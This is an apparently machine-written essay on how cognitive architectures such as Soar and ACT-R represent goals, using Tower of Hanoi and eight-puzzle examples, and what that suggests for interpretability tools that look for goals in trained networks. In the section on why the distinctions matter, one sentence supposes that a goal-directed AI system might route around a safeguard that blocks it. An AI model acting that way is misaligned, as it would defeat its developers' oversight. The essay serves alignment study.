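# What cognitive architecture research suggests about finding goals inside neural networks

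## What it means to look for a goal inside a network

Researchers in cognitive architecture, a branch of cognitive science, build theories of the fixed structures of a mind, such as its memory systems and its way of choosing actions. Each theory is called a cognitive architecture and usually takes the form of a running program. The approach goes back to the 1950s. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory to predict how a problem solver performs on a given task and to explain which processes it uses and which mechanisms carry them out.

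Researchers have disagreed for decades over whether a system that behaves purposefully must contain an explicit representation of its goal. Some cognitive architectures store the goal in a dedicated place, other models spread it over the whole system, and some accounts of purposeful behaviour do without a represented goal. The same question arises when an artificial neural network's behaviour looks aimed at a result. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute what they do, want to know whether anything inside the network represents that result.

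A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides action towards it. A behavioural regularity is a dependable pattern of behaviour that would occur whether or not the system represents the outcome the pattern leads to. The two can look identical to someone who observes only the system's behaviour.

### Two programs for the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, here A, B and C, and a stack of discs of different sizes. All the discs start on A with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to C one disc at a time, never putting a disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves.

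One program works by setting goals. It compares the board with the target, picks the largest disc that is out of place and sets the goal of moving that disc to C. If smaller discs are in the way, it sets the subgoal of clearing them onto the spare peg. A subgoal is an intermediate outcome pursued because it helps to reach a further one. In the lecture notes *Models of Problem Solving*, Goldwater (2010) writes this method as a handful of if-then rules. If the current goal can't be achieved directly, the program sets a goal to achieve its preconditions. If it can, the program moves the disc and drops the goal from the list. A program like this is a production system, in which if-then rules read and change a shared working memory that temporarily holds what the system is dealing with.

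The other program has no target. On odd-numbered moves, it shifts the smallest disc one step around the cycle A, C, B, A. On the moves in between, it makes the only legal move of another disc. *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata* (Allouche and Shallit, 2009) describes this method and reports that it is attributed to Raoul Olive, a nephew of Édouard Lucas, the mathematician who invented the puzzle.

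Both programs make the same seven moves. In the table, disc 1 is the smallest and disc 3 the largest, and each peg's discs are listed from bottom to top.

| After move | Disc moved | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 2 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 1, from A to C | 3 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2, from A to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, from C to B | 3 | 2 1 | – |
| 4 | 3, from A to C | – | 2 1 | 3 |
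| 5 | 1, from B to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2, from B to C | 1 | – | 3 2 |
| 7 | 1, from A to C | – | – | 3 2 1 |

The rule-follower even stops at the right moment. After move seven, its rule requires moving a disc other than the smallest, which is impossible because the other two pegs are empty. An observer with only this record could reasonably conclude that both programs were trying to get the tower to C.

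If we pause both programs after move three and move the smallest disc by hand from B to C, the board returns to its position after move two. The goal program compares the board with its target and finishes in five moves, starting by putting the smallest disc back on B. The rule-follower's own last move was of the smallest disc, so it must now move a different one, and its only legal option is to take the middle disc from B back to A. The next table gives the positions on pegs A, B and C in that order.

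| Moves since the interference | Goal program | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| 1 | 3 / 2 1 / – | 3 2 / – / 1 |
| 2 | – / 2 1 / 3 | 3 2 / 1 / – |
| 3 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 3 / 1 / 2 |
| 4 | 1 / – / 3 2 | 3 1 / – / 2 |
| 5 | – / – / 3 2 1 | 3 1 / 2 / – |
| 6 | finished | 3 / 2 / 1 |

After six moves, the rule-follower's discs are back where the hand left them, and the same kind of move is due next. The loop therefore repeats forever, and the largest disc never leaves A.

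Someone can send a system somewhere else by changing one setting even if nothing inside the system represents a goal. If someone reverses the rule-follower's cycle, so that the smallest disc travels from A to B to C, the seven moves build the tower on B, but nothing in the program stands for B. Allouche and Shallit point out that the direction to choose depends on the number of discs as well as on the final peg. The direction that takes three discs to C takes four discs to B. Only the person who sets the direction knows the target.

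Redirection is more informative when it comes halfway through. If we change the goal program's target from C to B after move three, it clears the two smaller discs off B and completes the tower there in seven more moves. This is retargeting, in which changing the represented goal makes the system pursue a different outcome with the same skills. If we reverse the rule-follower's cycle at the same point, it enters a different twelve-move loop in which no peg ever holds the full tower.

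### Equivalent performance, different skills

Herbert Simon's 1975 paper, *The Functional Equivalence of Problem Solving Skills*, used this puzzle to show that different strategies can produce the same solution. Goldwater lists the four classes of strategy Simon identified: breaking the problem into subproblems, two simpler strategies in which features of the changing board trigger the moves, and rote learning. According to McAllister's *Problem Solving and Beginning Programming* (1985), Simon divided the strategies into those driven mainly by goals and those driven mainly by stimuli. All of them can solve the puzzle in the minimum number of moves, but they differ in how much they load short-term memory, which concepts they need and what the solver has to check on the board.

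That last difference complicates what we can conclude from moving a disc by hand. In Simon's strategy of goal recursion, the solver works down through nested goals. *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task* (Welsh and Huizinga, 2005) reports Simon's view that this strategy does not require looking at the discs again, because the solver only has to keep track of which goals remain. A program that worked strictly in this way would have many goals and would still fail after the interference, because its next step would be to move the largest disc to C, where the smallest disc now blocks it. The goal program in the example recovers because it has a target and also re-reads the board. Recovery is therefore decent evidence for a goal, but failure to recover is much weaker evidence against one.

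Psychologists meet the same difficulty with people. Fum and Del Missier, in *Adaptive Selection of Problem Solving Strategies*, gave students eight four-disc problems and then simulated five strategies to see which could reproduce the students' errors. On the first problem, in the group told to use the fewest moves, three strategies predicted an error count within the 99% confidence interval around the students' average. One was perceptual, one looked ahead in a limited way, and one retrieved its goals from memory. More data helped, because only the perceptual strategy stayed within the interval on all eight problems for that group. But error counts reveal little about how someone is thinking, and Fum and Del Missier warn that behavioural data often cannot distinguish one model of a strategy from another.

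AI safety research makes a corresponding distinction between behavioural and mechanistic goal-directedness. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, defines the two roughly as follows. A system is goal-directed in the behavioural sense if describing it in terms of goals predicts what it does better than other explanations do. It is goal-directed in the mechanistic sense if its insides separate into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. The post's example is a maze-solver, which might run a systematic search or might rely on good rules of thumb. A commenter objected that these two kinds of maze-solver would behave alike only in the mazes that somebody had tried. The objection is right, since the Hanoi programs are equivalent over an undisturbed three-disc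 game but behave differently almost everywhere else.

### What makes something a goal

So far "goal" has meant little more than a stored target. David Abel, a computer scientist, and Mark Ho, a psychologist, give a fuller account in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which identifies two properties of goals. The first is that goals control rational behaviour. Someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon will train, eat well and turn up at the start, because those things make success more likely. This separates goals from desires, which may not affect behaviour, and from habits, which may affect it without being rational.

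Goals are also compositional: they combine with other representations in ways that change behaviour systematically. If the runner also has the goal of avoiding injury, they still practise but lengthen their runs gradually. If they then learn that stretching prevents injury, they add it to their routine. Abel and Ho regard this capacity to combine with knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists rely on it in outcome devaluation, where they make an outcome unwanted and test whether the action that produced it declines without further training.

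Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has one route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals and then work out a new route.

The Hanoi programs differ in the same way. If the request is now to put the two larger discs on C and the smallest on A, the goal program can take this position as its target, and it stops after six moves. The rule-follower passes through the same position on its way to C but doesn't stop there, and reversing the direction of its cycle wouldn't make it do so. It has no way to represent the new request, just as it had no way to represent the fact that a disc had moved.

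Abel and Ho treat the two properties as the motivation for most formal accounts of goals, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. This seems right, because a system might combine its goals with some kinds of knowledge and not others, and a strict definition would force a yes or no answer in such mixed cases.

### Three separate questions

An investigator looking for a goal inside a system has to establish whether the system contains a state that could represent a goal, what outcome that state represents, and whether that state drives action. An investigator who has answered only one of these questions can easily believe they have answered all three.

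Suppose someone adds the entry "target: C" to the rule-follower's memory, and no rule ever reads it. The entry represents the right outcome, but deleting it wouldn't change any move. The direction of the cycle does affect the moves, and reversing it changes where the tower ends up. But it represents which way the smallest disc goes next, and it corresponds to a particular final peg only while the number of discs stays fixed.

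It can be hard to tell what a state inside a network represents, even when the state clearly matters. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a reward function specifies the goal by assigning a number to each experience. But a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho argue that such numbers get their meaning from the preferences they express among ways of behaving, and different sets of numbers can express the same preferences. A researcher who found a reward-like quantity inside a network would therefore have to work out what it represents from how it ranks courses of action, not from its size.

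These distinctions matter because developers can observe an AI system only in the situations they try, and have to predict how it will behave in the rest. If good behaviour in testing is a regularity, an unfamiliar situation may break it, as moving the disc by hand broke the rule-follower's. If the system represents an outcome and acts to bring it about, it may find another way when something blocks the first. This is useful when the outcome is the intended one, but dangerous when the outcome is wrong and the obstacle is a safeguard. Developers can also hope to correct a represented goal directly, whereas they may need to correct a collection of regularities case by case. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that a system which behaves in a goal-directed way will also be goal-directed internally, given sufficiently complicated goals and diverse environments.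 It leaves open whether a large enough collection of rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

### Looking inside a network

Anyone can open the Hanoi programs and read their rules, but a neural network has no rules written out to read. It consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. The network also computes numbers called activations, which vary with the input. The units have no labels, and a piece of information may be stored as a pattern across many units rather than in any single one. Researchers call this a distributed representation.

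Researchers often use three tools to look for goals inside a network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from the network's activations, such as which square a game-playing network is heading for. In activation patching, researchers replace activations from one run with those from another and see whether the behaviour changes. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations, or scale a feature up or down, to change behaviour. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not whether the network uses it. Patching and steering can test whether the network uses it, because they change the activations and let researchers see the effect on behaviour.

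Even a probe and a patch together can mislead. Suppose an investigator records the rule-follower's settings over many three-disc games, half with the cycle running each way, and trains a probe to predict the final peg. The probe will be right every time, because the direction of the cycle determines the final peg when there are three discs. If the investigator then copies the direction setting, before the first move, from a game that ends on B into one that would have ended on C, the tower goes to B. By both tests, the investigator has found the program's goal. But with a fourth disc, the same direction leads to the other peg, so the probe will predict C for a tower that ends on B.

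## Goals as explicit symbols: Soar and production systems

The goal program for the Tower of Hanoi kept its target as an entry in memory that its rules could read. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a general account of problem solving on this arrangement. With John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, Newell later developed that account into Soar, a cognitive architecture from the early 1980s that is still in use. Soar's goals are explicit symbols in memory, which rules can match and follow to other stored information. But Soar's learning mechanism makes many of its subgoals disappear with practice, which matters to anyone trying to find them.

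### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon presented in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), used means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the desired one and picks out a difference. It then looks for an operator (an action that changes the situation) that tends to reduce that kind of difference. If the operator's preconditions hold, the program applies it and compares again. If they don't, meeting them becomes a subgoal, which the program handles in the same way.

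Suppose a parcel has to reach another city. The difference is in location, which driving can reduce. But the car has no fuel, so getting fuel becomes a subgoal with its own difference and operators. The goal program for the Tower of Hanoi used the same method to clear the smaller discs out of the way of the largest.

The method contains nothing about parcels or discs. To use it on a new kind of problem, a programmer supplies the objects, the operators and a record of which operators reduce which differences. The desired situation must be represented as data, because the program cannot compute a difference without it.

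### The case for storing goals

*Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) describes a goal as both knowledge of the situation a person desires and a commitment to govern behaviour to obtain it. A goal representation has the same two parts.

One reason to store goals separately is that the same knowledge can then serve many goals. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) describes an ideal agent that takes an action whenever it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. For such an agent, "once knowledge is acquired, it is available for all future goals".

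The eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one empty cell, illustrates the saving. In Soar's version, describing a new target arrangement creates a new problem, but the rules for moving tiles stay the same. The player can reach 181,440 arrangements from any starting position, and a system that simply stored a response to each one would need a new set of responses for every new target.

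This argument from economy gives a designer a good reason to separate goals from knowledge, but it doesn't prove that every capable system must do so. A system that always pursues the same outcome has much less to gain from separating them.

A system with explicit goals can also take on new ones through instruction. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes an agent that follows spoken commands. It imagines the word "WOW", turns it upside down, recognises "MOM", and reports when it last saw that person's sister. For each command, rules parse the words, retrieve their meanings and place a representation of the command in working memory, where other rules act on it. A new command requires no changes to the rules, but the agent must already have rules that can interpret each part of it, so instruction works by combining existing abilities.

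*SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) lists learning from instruction and acquiring new tasks automatically among the early system's missing capabilities. Programmers had to write in each task by hand.

The third argument is that a system can work on a goal before it knows how to reach it. A behavioural regularity needs a response that already fits the situation, whereas someone can describe a desired situation without knowing how to bring it about. Newell and colleagues gave Soar seven rules that defined the eight puzzle but contained no advice on choosing moves. Soar searched haphazardly and, given enough time, found a solution. The target only determined when this search stopped. Adding a rule that favoured any move taking a tile to its target cell made the target also influence which moves Soar chose.

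Newell and colleagues turned this position into a hypothesis about intelligence in general: "Control in a general intelligence is maintained by a symbolic goal system." They reported that AI researchers in 1987 accepted it almost universally for systems of any scope.

### How Soar chooses what to do

Soar's working memory describes the current situation, including what the agent perceives, its active goals and the intermediate results of its reasoning. Soar stores its long-term knowledge of how to act as if-then rules, which makes it a production system. It fires all matching rules in parallel and chooses between operators, whereas many production systems pick one matching rule at a time and carry out its action.

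Separate rules propose an operator, evaluate it and apply it. Laird gives the example of a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward if the current goal is to pick something up and the target is visible, straight ahead, still out of reach and unobstructed. Because the goal is one of the rule's conditions, the same view of the object would not trigger the rule if the robot had a different goal.

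Soar represents proposals and evaluations as preferences. A preference can mark an operator as acceptable, rejected, better or worse than another, the best or worst available, or interchangeable with another. Current versions also allow numeric preferences, which estimate future reward and which the system can adjust by trial and error.

Soar runs through these steps in a repeating decision cycle:

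1. New information from the senses and from other memories enters working memory.
2. Rules add inferences, proposals and evaluations until no more rules have anything to add.
3. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects an operator.
4. Rules for the selected operator carry it out, changing working memory or issuing a command to move.
5. Any commands go out to the motor system, and the cycle starts again.

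Soar has changed how it stores goals. In the 1987 version, each goal had its own slot in a stack, and only the architecture could fill that slot. Laird writes that the current version has no predefined structure for goals, so a task goal is ordinary content in working memory that serves as a goal because of how the rules use it. ACT-R, the other long-established architecture, goes further by treating goals much like any other memory. An investigator could find a goal in the 1987 program by its location, but in the current one they would also have to look at which rules use it.

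### When Soar gets stuck

Soar reaches an impasse when the preferences don't settle on an operator, or when no rule can carry out the one selected. It then creates a substate (called a subgoal in older papers), which is a new workspace in working memory for resolving the impasse. The substate has its own preferences and gives access to everything in the state above it. Soar works inside it with the same decision cycle, and if it reaches another impasse there, it creates another substate below.

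Laird distinguishes three types of impasse.

| Impasse | What has happened | Usual work in the substate |
|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | Find operators that suit the situation |
| Operator tie or conflict | Rules propose several operators, and the preferences are incomplete or contradictory | Compare the options and create new preferences |
| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected, because no rules can apply it or because the action takes time | Carry it out through smaller operators, or wait |

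The 1987 version treated ties and conflicts as separate types of impasse and had another type for when rules rejected the current choice and left no alternative.

Newell and colleagues call this arrangement universal subgoaling because any problematic decision can give rise to a substate. Programmers don't have to anticipate where the system will need a subgoal, because it creates one whenever it lacks the knowledge to make a decision.

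Newell and colleagues trace the process on an eight-puzzle problem. The table shows the starting position, the position after one move and the target, with a dash for the empty cell.

| Row | Start | After moving tile 6 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 8 3 | 2 8 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Middle | 1 6 4 | 1 – 4 | 8 – 4 |
| Bottom | 7 – 5 | 7 6 5 | 7 6 5 |

At the start, Soar can slide tile 6 down, tile 5 left or tile 7 right. In this run, it has no rule that favours any of these moves, so a tie arises and Soar creates a substate for choosing one.

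In this substate, Soar evaluates the options, starting with tile 6. No rule gives a value for that move, so Soar reaches another impasse and creates another substate. There, it tries the move on an internal copy of the board and compares the outcome with the target. Tile 6 is now in its target cell, so Soar gives the move a value of 1. This value is the result of the lower substate, which then ends.

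Soar evaluates the other two moves in the same way. Each would take a tile out of its target cell, so each gets a value of −1. Rules turn the three values into preferences for moving tile 6, which breaks the tie. The remaining substate then disappears, and Soar makes the move in the original problem.

Someone watching the board would have seen only one tile slide down, but at the deepest point working memory held three goals: reaching the target arrangement, choosing a move, and finding the value of moving tile 6.

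A substate can also end before Soar has finished its work there. Laird describes an agent building a tower that can't decide which block to pick up. If a person removes all but one of the blocks, only one proposal remains, so the impasse ends and the substate disappears.

### What practice removes

Whenever a substate produces a result, Soar also learns a new rule through a mechanism called chunking. Chunking traces back through the rules that fired in the substate to find which facts from the higher state the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the result becomes its action. The next time the same conditions hold, the rule supplies the result immediately, so no impasse arises and no subgoal appears.

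In the eight-puzzle example, the new rule gives a value of 1 to any move that slides a tile into its target cell. It applies to every tile because the reasoning didn't depend on the tile being number 6.

Learning can greatly reduce the number of positions Soar examines. Soar examined 20 positions to solve one eight-puzzle problem without learning, and 15 with learning switched on, because rules it learned early in the problem helped later on. When it solved the same problem again, it examined only 10 and no longer needed to search. Practice on a different eight-puzzle problem reduced the original 20 positions to 16.

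Newell and colleagues found the same pattern in a more practical task. Their program R1-Soar reproduced part of R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers. Without advice on which operators to choose, R1-Soar needed 1,731 decisions for one small job. With learning on, it needed 485, and only 7 when it repeated the job.

In a larger test with 15 computer orders, Soar learned from a substate only if the work there needed no further substates. The lowest subgoals therefore disappeared first, and an investigator who looked inside Soar between the two rounds of learning would still have found some of the higher subgoals but not the lowest ones. After both rounds, total decisions had fallen by 84%.

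Even in an architecture built on explicit goals, a practised skill can run without posting its subgoals, so failing to find a subgoal may mean that it was compiled away. Cooper and Shallice's schema model also has explicit goals, but it keeps them even for a routine like making coffee. Laird notes that Soar itself doesn't use chunking when decisions in the substate depend on numeric preferences, because the same reasoning might not give the same result next time.

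What happens to the higher goal depends on what the learned rule checks. The eight-puzzle rule still checks the target arrangement, so changing the target changes which moves the rule favours. The overall goal therefore remains present and active after the subgoals have gone.

Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, give a contrasting example. Their model of a baseball pitcher has the goal of getting the batter out and can't choose between a curve ball and a fast ball. In the substate, it recalls a windy game in which a left-handed batter hit a fast ball for a home run, so it prefers the curve. The rule it learns checks for wind, a left-handed batter and the availability of both pitches. It doesn't check whether getting the batter out is still the goal, so a preference produced by reasoning about a goal has become a behavioural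 regularity. If the goal changed while both pitches remained available, the rule would still favour the curve ball unless other knowledge overrode it.

Learned rules can also preserve mistakes. The eight-puzzle evaluation counts tiles in their target cells, which is an imperfect measure of progress, and Newell and colleagues point out that its imperfections end up in the rules. When Soar later applies those rules, it no longer does the reasoning that would explain the imperfections.

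This explanation has limits when a subgoal is missing from a neural network. Soar solves a problem with explicit subgoals and then compiles the work, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly, and the network may never have had an explicit subgoal. If researchers could always say that a missing goal had been compiled away, no result could count against the theory. The explanation needs independent evidence, such as a subgoal that researchers can find earlier in training or that reappears when the network faces an unfamiliar problem.

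### Rebuilding Soar in a neural network

Cho, Rosenbloom and Dolan (1991) wrote in *Neuro-Soar* that neural network researchers had paid little attention to how a system sets and achieves a wide range of goals. To address this, they rebuilt Soar out of simple connected units. The network had four parts: one for working memory, one for the rules, one for matching the two and one for preferences.

Each unit in working memory stood for a single possible fact, such as block A being on block B. A fact's unit stayed active only while a chain of active units connected it to the goal's unit. Matching also began from the goal and spread outwards. Units for the possible operators inhibited one another until one was selected, and the preferences biased the selection.

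Cho and colleagues tested the network on two problems with toy blocks. One was to unstack a tower of three. The other was Sussman's anomaly, a well-known puzzle in which finishing one part of the target tower too early interferes with building the rest. With eight rules, the network chose the same sequence of operators as Soar did with the same knowledge. It needed 2,412 units, of which 2,148 matched rules to facts.

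This shows that a network can contain an explicit goal and act on it. It doesn't show that training would produce one, because Cho and colleagues designed the units and connections themselves. They also gave each fact its own unit, and left open how the system would perform with a distributed representation or a more typical neural learning method.

Neuro-Soar also lacked Soar's most distinctive feature, its handling of impasses. A run ended when it reached an impasse, and Cho and colleagues had not yet built impasse detection, subgoals, multiple problem spaces or learning. *The Soar architecture as a basis for general intelligence* sets out a hierarchy of time scales in which accessing a symbol takes about 10 milliseconds, an elementary choice about 100 milliseconds, a simple series of operators about a second and attaining a goal about ten seconds. Neuro-Soar covered the first three of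 these levels but not goal attainment.

### What Soar predicts inside a trained network

If a trained network handled goals as Soar does, it would contain a state that represents the desired outcome, separate from the skills that bring it about. A probe trained to read that state in some situations should also work in others, because the same skills must be able to use the state everywhere. Soar's history gives less reason to expect the state to have a fixed location, since only the older version had a slot reserved for goals.

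The state should also persist. As a network works through an eight-puzzle, the activations that represent the board should change with every move, but those that represent the target should keep the same content until the network reaches it. A subgoal should disappear sooner, once the network resolves the difficulty or circumstances remove it.

Researchers should be able to overwrite the goal partway through a task and see the network pursue the new outcome with its existing skills. In Soar, a change higher in the stack ends the substates below it, so if researchers replace a network's main goal by activation patching, any subgoals that served the old one should also vanish soon afterwards.

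Subgoals should appear mainly when the task is new or difficult, especially when several actions look about equally good. They should become harder to find as training makes the same problems routine. A search confined to familiar problems would therefore miss most of the subgoals Soar predicts, so researchers should compare familiar problems with ones the network has to work out. The main goal could remain readable throughout training, as the target does in the eight puzzle, if the practised skill still depends on it.

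## Goals as ordinary memories: ACT-R and goal retrieval

A goal in Soar stays available until the system achieves it or drops it, but people can forget theirs. They take their copies and leave the original in the photocopier, or come back from a phone call unable to remember what they were doing. Researchers who accept that people represent goals explicitly therefore disagree about whether the mind keeps a goal in a protected place of its own or stores it like any other memory, which fades and gets confused with similar ones.

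This dispute took place largely within ACT-R, an architecture that the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. ACT-R is a production system, like Soar. It stores facts in units called chunks, and each chunk has an activation, a single number that affects how easily the system can retrieve it. This kind of activation is different from the activations of a neural network.

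### A stack that never forgets

The 1998 version of ACT-R kept its goals on a stack, and the goal on top directed behaviour. A new subgoal went on top of the stack and came off when the system achieved it. The goal underneath then directed behaviour.

In a four-disc Tower of Hanoi, the largest disc, number 4, has to move from peg A to peg C. Disc 3 must first move to B, which requires moving disc 2 to C, which in turn requires moving disc 1 to B. The program's stack then holds four goals, with "disc 1 to B" on top. Once the program has moved disc 1, "disc 2 to C" is on top. The program always retrieves the right goal, no matter how long ago it set that goal or what it has done since.

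Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue in *Memory for goals* that this perfect memory began as a convenience. Researchers studying how people break problems into steps could assume that each goal would be there when needed, and study memory later. Other psychologists then cited the special treatment of goals in Anderson's theories to support their own claims. Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who presented the 1998 version, admitted that they were not "particularly sanguine" about it.

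A stack also fixes the order in which a system can take up its goals, because the system can reach only the top one. The Tower of Hanoi can't test whether people have this restriction, since the puzzle's rules impose the same order. VanLehn, Ball and Kowalski (1989), in *Non-LIFO Execution of Cognitive Procedures*, used subtraction instead, and recorded the order in which 26 schoolchildren wrote down their working. The standard method finishes each column before starting the next. Eight of the children sometimes used a different order, and some of them did all the borrowing first and then filled in the answers from the left. One child solved four problems in the standard order, four by borrowing first, two in another way and two with a mixture.

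VanLehn and colleagues could explain nearly all of this variation by assuming that the children could work on any unfinished goal and had a few faulty preferences about which to choose. Models with a stack could also reproduce the behaviour, but only with extra assumptions that the researchers found implausible. The researchers had picked children who made unusual errors, so we can't infer from the experiment how common such flexibility is.

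By 2004, ACT-R had a single goal buffer instead. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a small store that holds one chunk at a time and can be read by the rules. As in Soar, the current goal helps determine how the system responds to an input. A goal that is no longer in the buffer stays among the system's other memories until something retrieves it.

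### The time it takes to retrieve a goal

If goals are ordinary memories, retrieving one should take time and sometimes fail. In 2001, Anderson and Scott Douglass tested this prediction with Tower of Hanoi problems that took 15 moves. They trained people to use one strategy so they could tell how many subgoals each move required. Both speed and accuracy depended strongly on that number. Working out and storing goals affected how long people took to move, but retrieving them had the largest effect. The results also suggested that goals decay as other memories do.

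Anderson and colleagues describe a follow-up in which people made one move every 16 seconds while a scanner recorded their brain activity every four seconds. Activity in three regions varied with the number of subgoals. This complicates the idea of a single goal buffer, and Anderson and colleagues accept that different parts of a goal may be stored in different places.

In an earlier experiment by Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere, people solving a four-disc problem without a wasted move took an average of 9.7 seconds on their first move, 6.6 on their ninth and 5.4 on their thirteenth. All the other moves took between 2.0 and 3.1 seconds. The slow moves come when the solver has to plan how to free the largest disc that is still out of place. That plan takes four goals at the first move, three at the ninth and two at the thirteenth.

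Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere took such timings as evidence that a hierarchy of goals can control behaviour. They had given participants a hint that favoured this strategy, and they acknowledged that a sceptic might attribute the pattern to the logical structure of the puzzle. The timings also don't show how people store their goals, because a model with a stack fits them as well as a model without one.

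### Decay, competition and cues

Altmann and Trafton's model has no special store for goals. Whichever goal is most active when the system consults its memory directs behaviour. Part of a goal's activation comes from its history, according to ACT-R's equation for base-level activation:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the time since one past use of the memory, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. At that value, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age, so frequent and recent use both raise activation.

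Suppose someone filling in a tax form stops to look up an account number. After finding it, they have to remember what they were doing. The table gives invented times for each goal's past uses.

| Goal | Seconds since each use | Sum | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the form | 100, 81, 64, 49 | 0.48 | −0.74 |
| Find the account number | 16, 4 | 0.75 | −0.29 |

The suspended goal has been used twice as many times, but the person retrieves the more recent goal instead, even though they have already achieved it.

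A cue can reverse the result. In ACT-R, whatever a person is attending to adds activation to the memories linked with it. The amount added is the cue's share of attention multiplied by the strength of the link. In many models, that strength is about 2 − ln(f), where f is the number of memories linked to the cue. If the half-completed form gets half of the person's attention and reminds them only of the goal of completing it, it adds 1.0. This raises the goal's activation to 0.26, which is enough to reverse the result. If the form instead reminds them of four things, including the goal but not the account number, it adds only 0.31 to the goal. The goal's activation then reaches −0.43, which is still too low for it to be retrieved.

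Activation also fluctuates at random, so these figures show only which goal the system will probably retrieve. The system can retrieve a goal only if its activation exceeds a threshold. With a typical amount of noise, it would retrieve a goal whose activation before noise is 0.5 above the threshold about 78% of the time, and one 0.5 below it about 22% of the time.

Older memories fade more slowly, so in this example the suspended goal would become more active than the current one without a cue if the person used neither for about another 12 seconds. Altmann and Trafton mostly consider goals that have had equal use, where the newer goal stays more active until a cue boosts the older one. For this case, they simplify the equation by assuming that a goal's n uses are evenly spread over its lifetime T, which makes the sum roughly 2n/√T. Dropping the factor of 2, which changes every goal's activation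 by the same amount, leaves ln(n/√T).

A new goal also competes with all the goals that came before it. In the model, the system overcomes this by rehearsing the new goal about ten times a second before acting on it. But a goal rehearsed too much will interfere with later ones. Altmann and Trafton calculate that if a new goal arises every seven seconds, one to two seconds of rehearsal is about right, half a second is too little, and three seconds is too much. People in the Tower of Hanoi experiment spent about 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that needed planning, which leaves time for that much rehearsal and for working out the next subgoal.

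### Errors as the deciding evidence

A perfect stack and a fallible memory lead to different predictions about mistakes. Altmann and Trafton fitted their model to the move times from the earlier experiment, then used it with the same settings to predict how many moves people would need.

| | Four discs | Five discs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible moves | 15 | 31 |
| Model with a stack | 15 | 31 |
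| Memory-for-goals model | 17.7 | 50.6 |
| People | 19.2 | 53.5 |

The model makes mistakes when noise causes it to retrieve the wrong goal, such as one left over from an earlier problem. It relies on memory more in the larger puzzle, so it makes proportionally more mistakes there, as people do.

This is good evidence against a stack with perfect memory, but weaker evidence against special arrangements for goals in general. Anderson and Douglass also stored goals as ordinary memories, but they gave each subgoal a pointer to the goal it served. In their model, a goal could fade until it could no longer be retrieved, but another goal could never be retrieved in its place.

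Some evidence also suggests that goals differ from other memories. Goschke and Kuhl found in 1993 that people remember a set of actions better if they expect to perform it than if they expect to watch someone else perform it. Altmann and Trafton reply that participants had two seconds to rehearse after learning which actions they would perform. They predict that the advantage will shrink if participants have no chance to rehearse.

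### Returning after an interruption

In the model, a cue can restore a goal after an interruption only if the person linked the two beforehand, so the cue has to be present both when they set the goal aside and when they come back to it. In the photocopier example, wanting copies is the cue that reminds people of the steps involved, including taking the original, but it weakens once they have their copies.

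Hodgetts and Jones (2005), in *Interrupting Problem Solving*, found that interrupting people with even a brief, unrelated task made them slower to resume a problem, whereas a goal stack predicts no delay. People took longer to resume when the interrupting task was more demanding and when it came earlier in the problem.

Altmann and Trafton (2007) measured how long this effect lasts. They timed the first ten responses people made after an interruption, which together took about 15 seconds, and repeated this over three blocks of trials. Response times fell in a smooth curve across all ten. If people recovered their goal in a single step, most of the delay should have been in the first response. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people retrieve the context of a task piece by piece, and that each piece helps bring back the next.

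Trafton and Harrison (2023) have since applied the theory to remembering to do something later, in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*. In these cases, a person may not think of the goal at all until the right moment arrives.

### Working the goal out again

Kurt VanLehn and William Ball proposed that people sometimes reconstruct goals from the visible state of a problem instead of retrieving them from memory. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can do this by comparing the board with the target again and working back down through the subgoals.

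Altmann and Trafton tested a version of their model with goal retrieval switched off, so that whenever its simple rules of thumb didn't supply a move, it had to plan again from the board. On four-disc problems, it still matched people's move times fairly well. On five-disc problems, it was much too slow on at least four moves, and the share of the variation in move times it explained fell from 95% to 52%. People therefore seem to store goals when reconstructing them would take a lot of work, but an experiment with only four-disc problems would hardly have shown this.

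The choice may also depend on how easy it is to check the target. Morgan and Patrick (2013), in *Paying the price works*, made people do more to see the target position of a four-disc puzzle, to encourage them to plan in their heads. The extra work improved their solutions and reduced the harm from interruptions.

### When a goal would be readable

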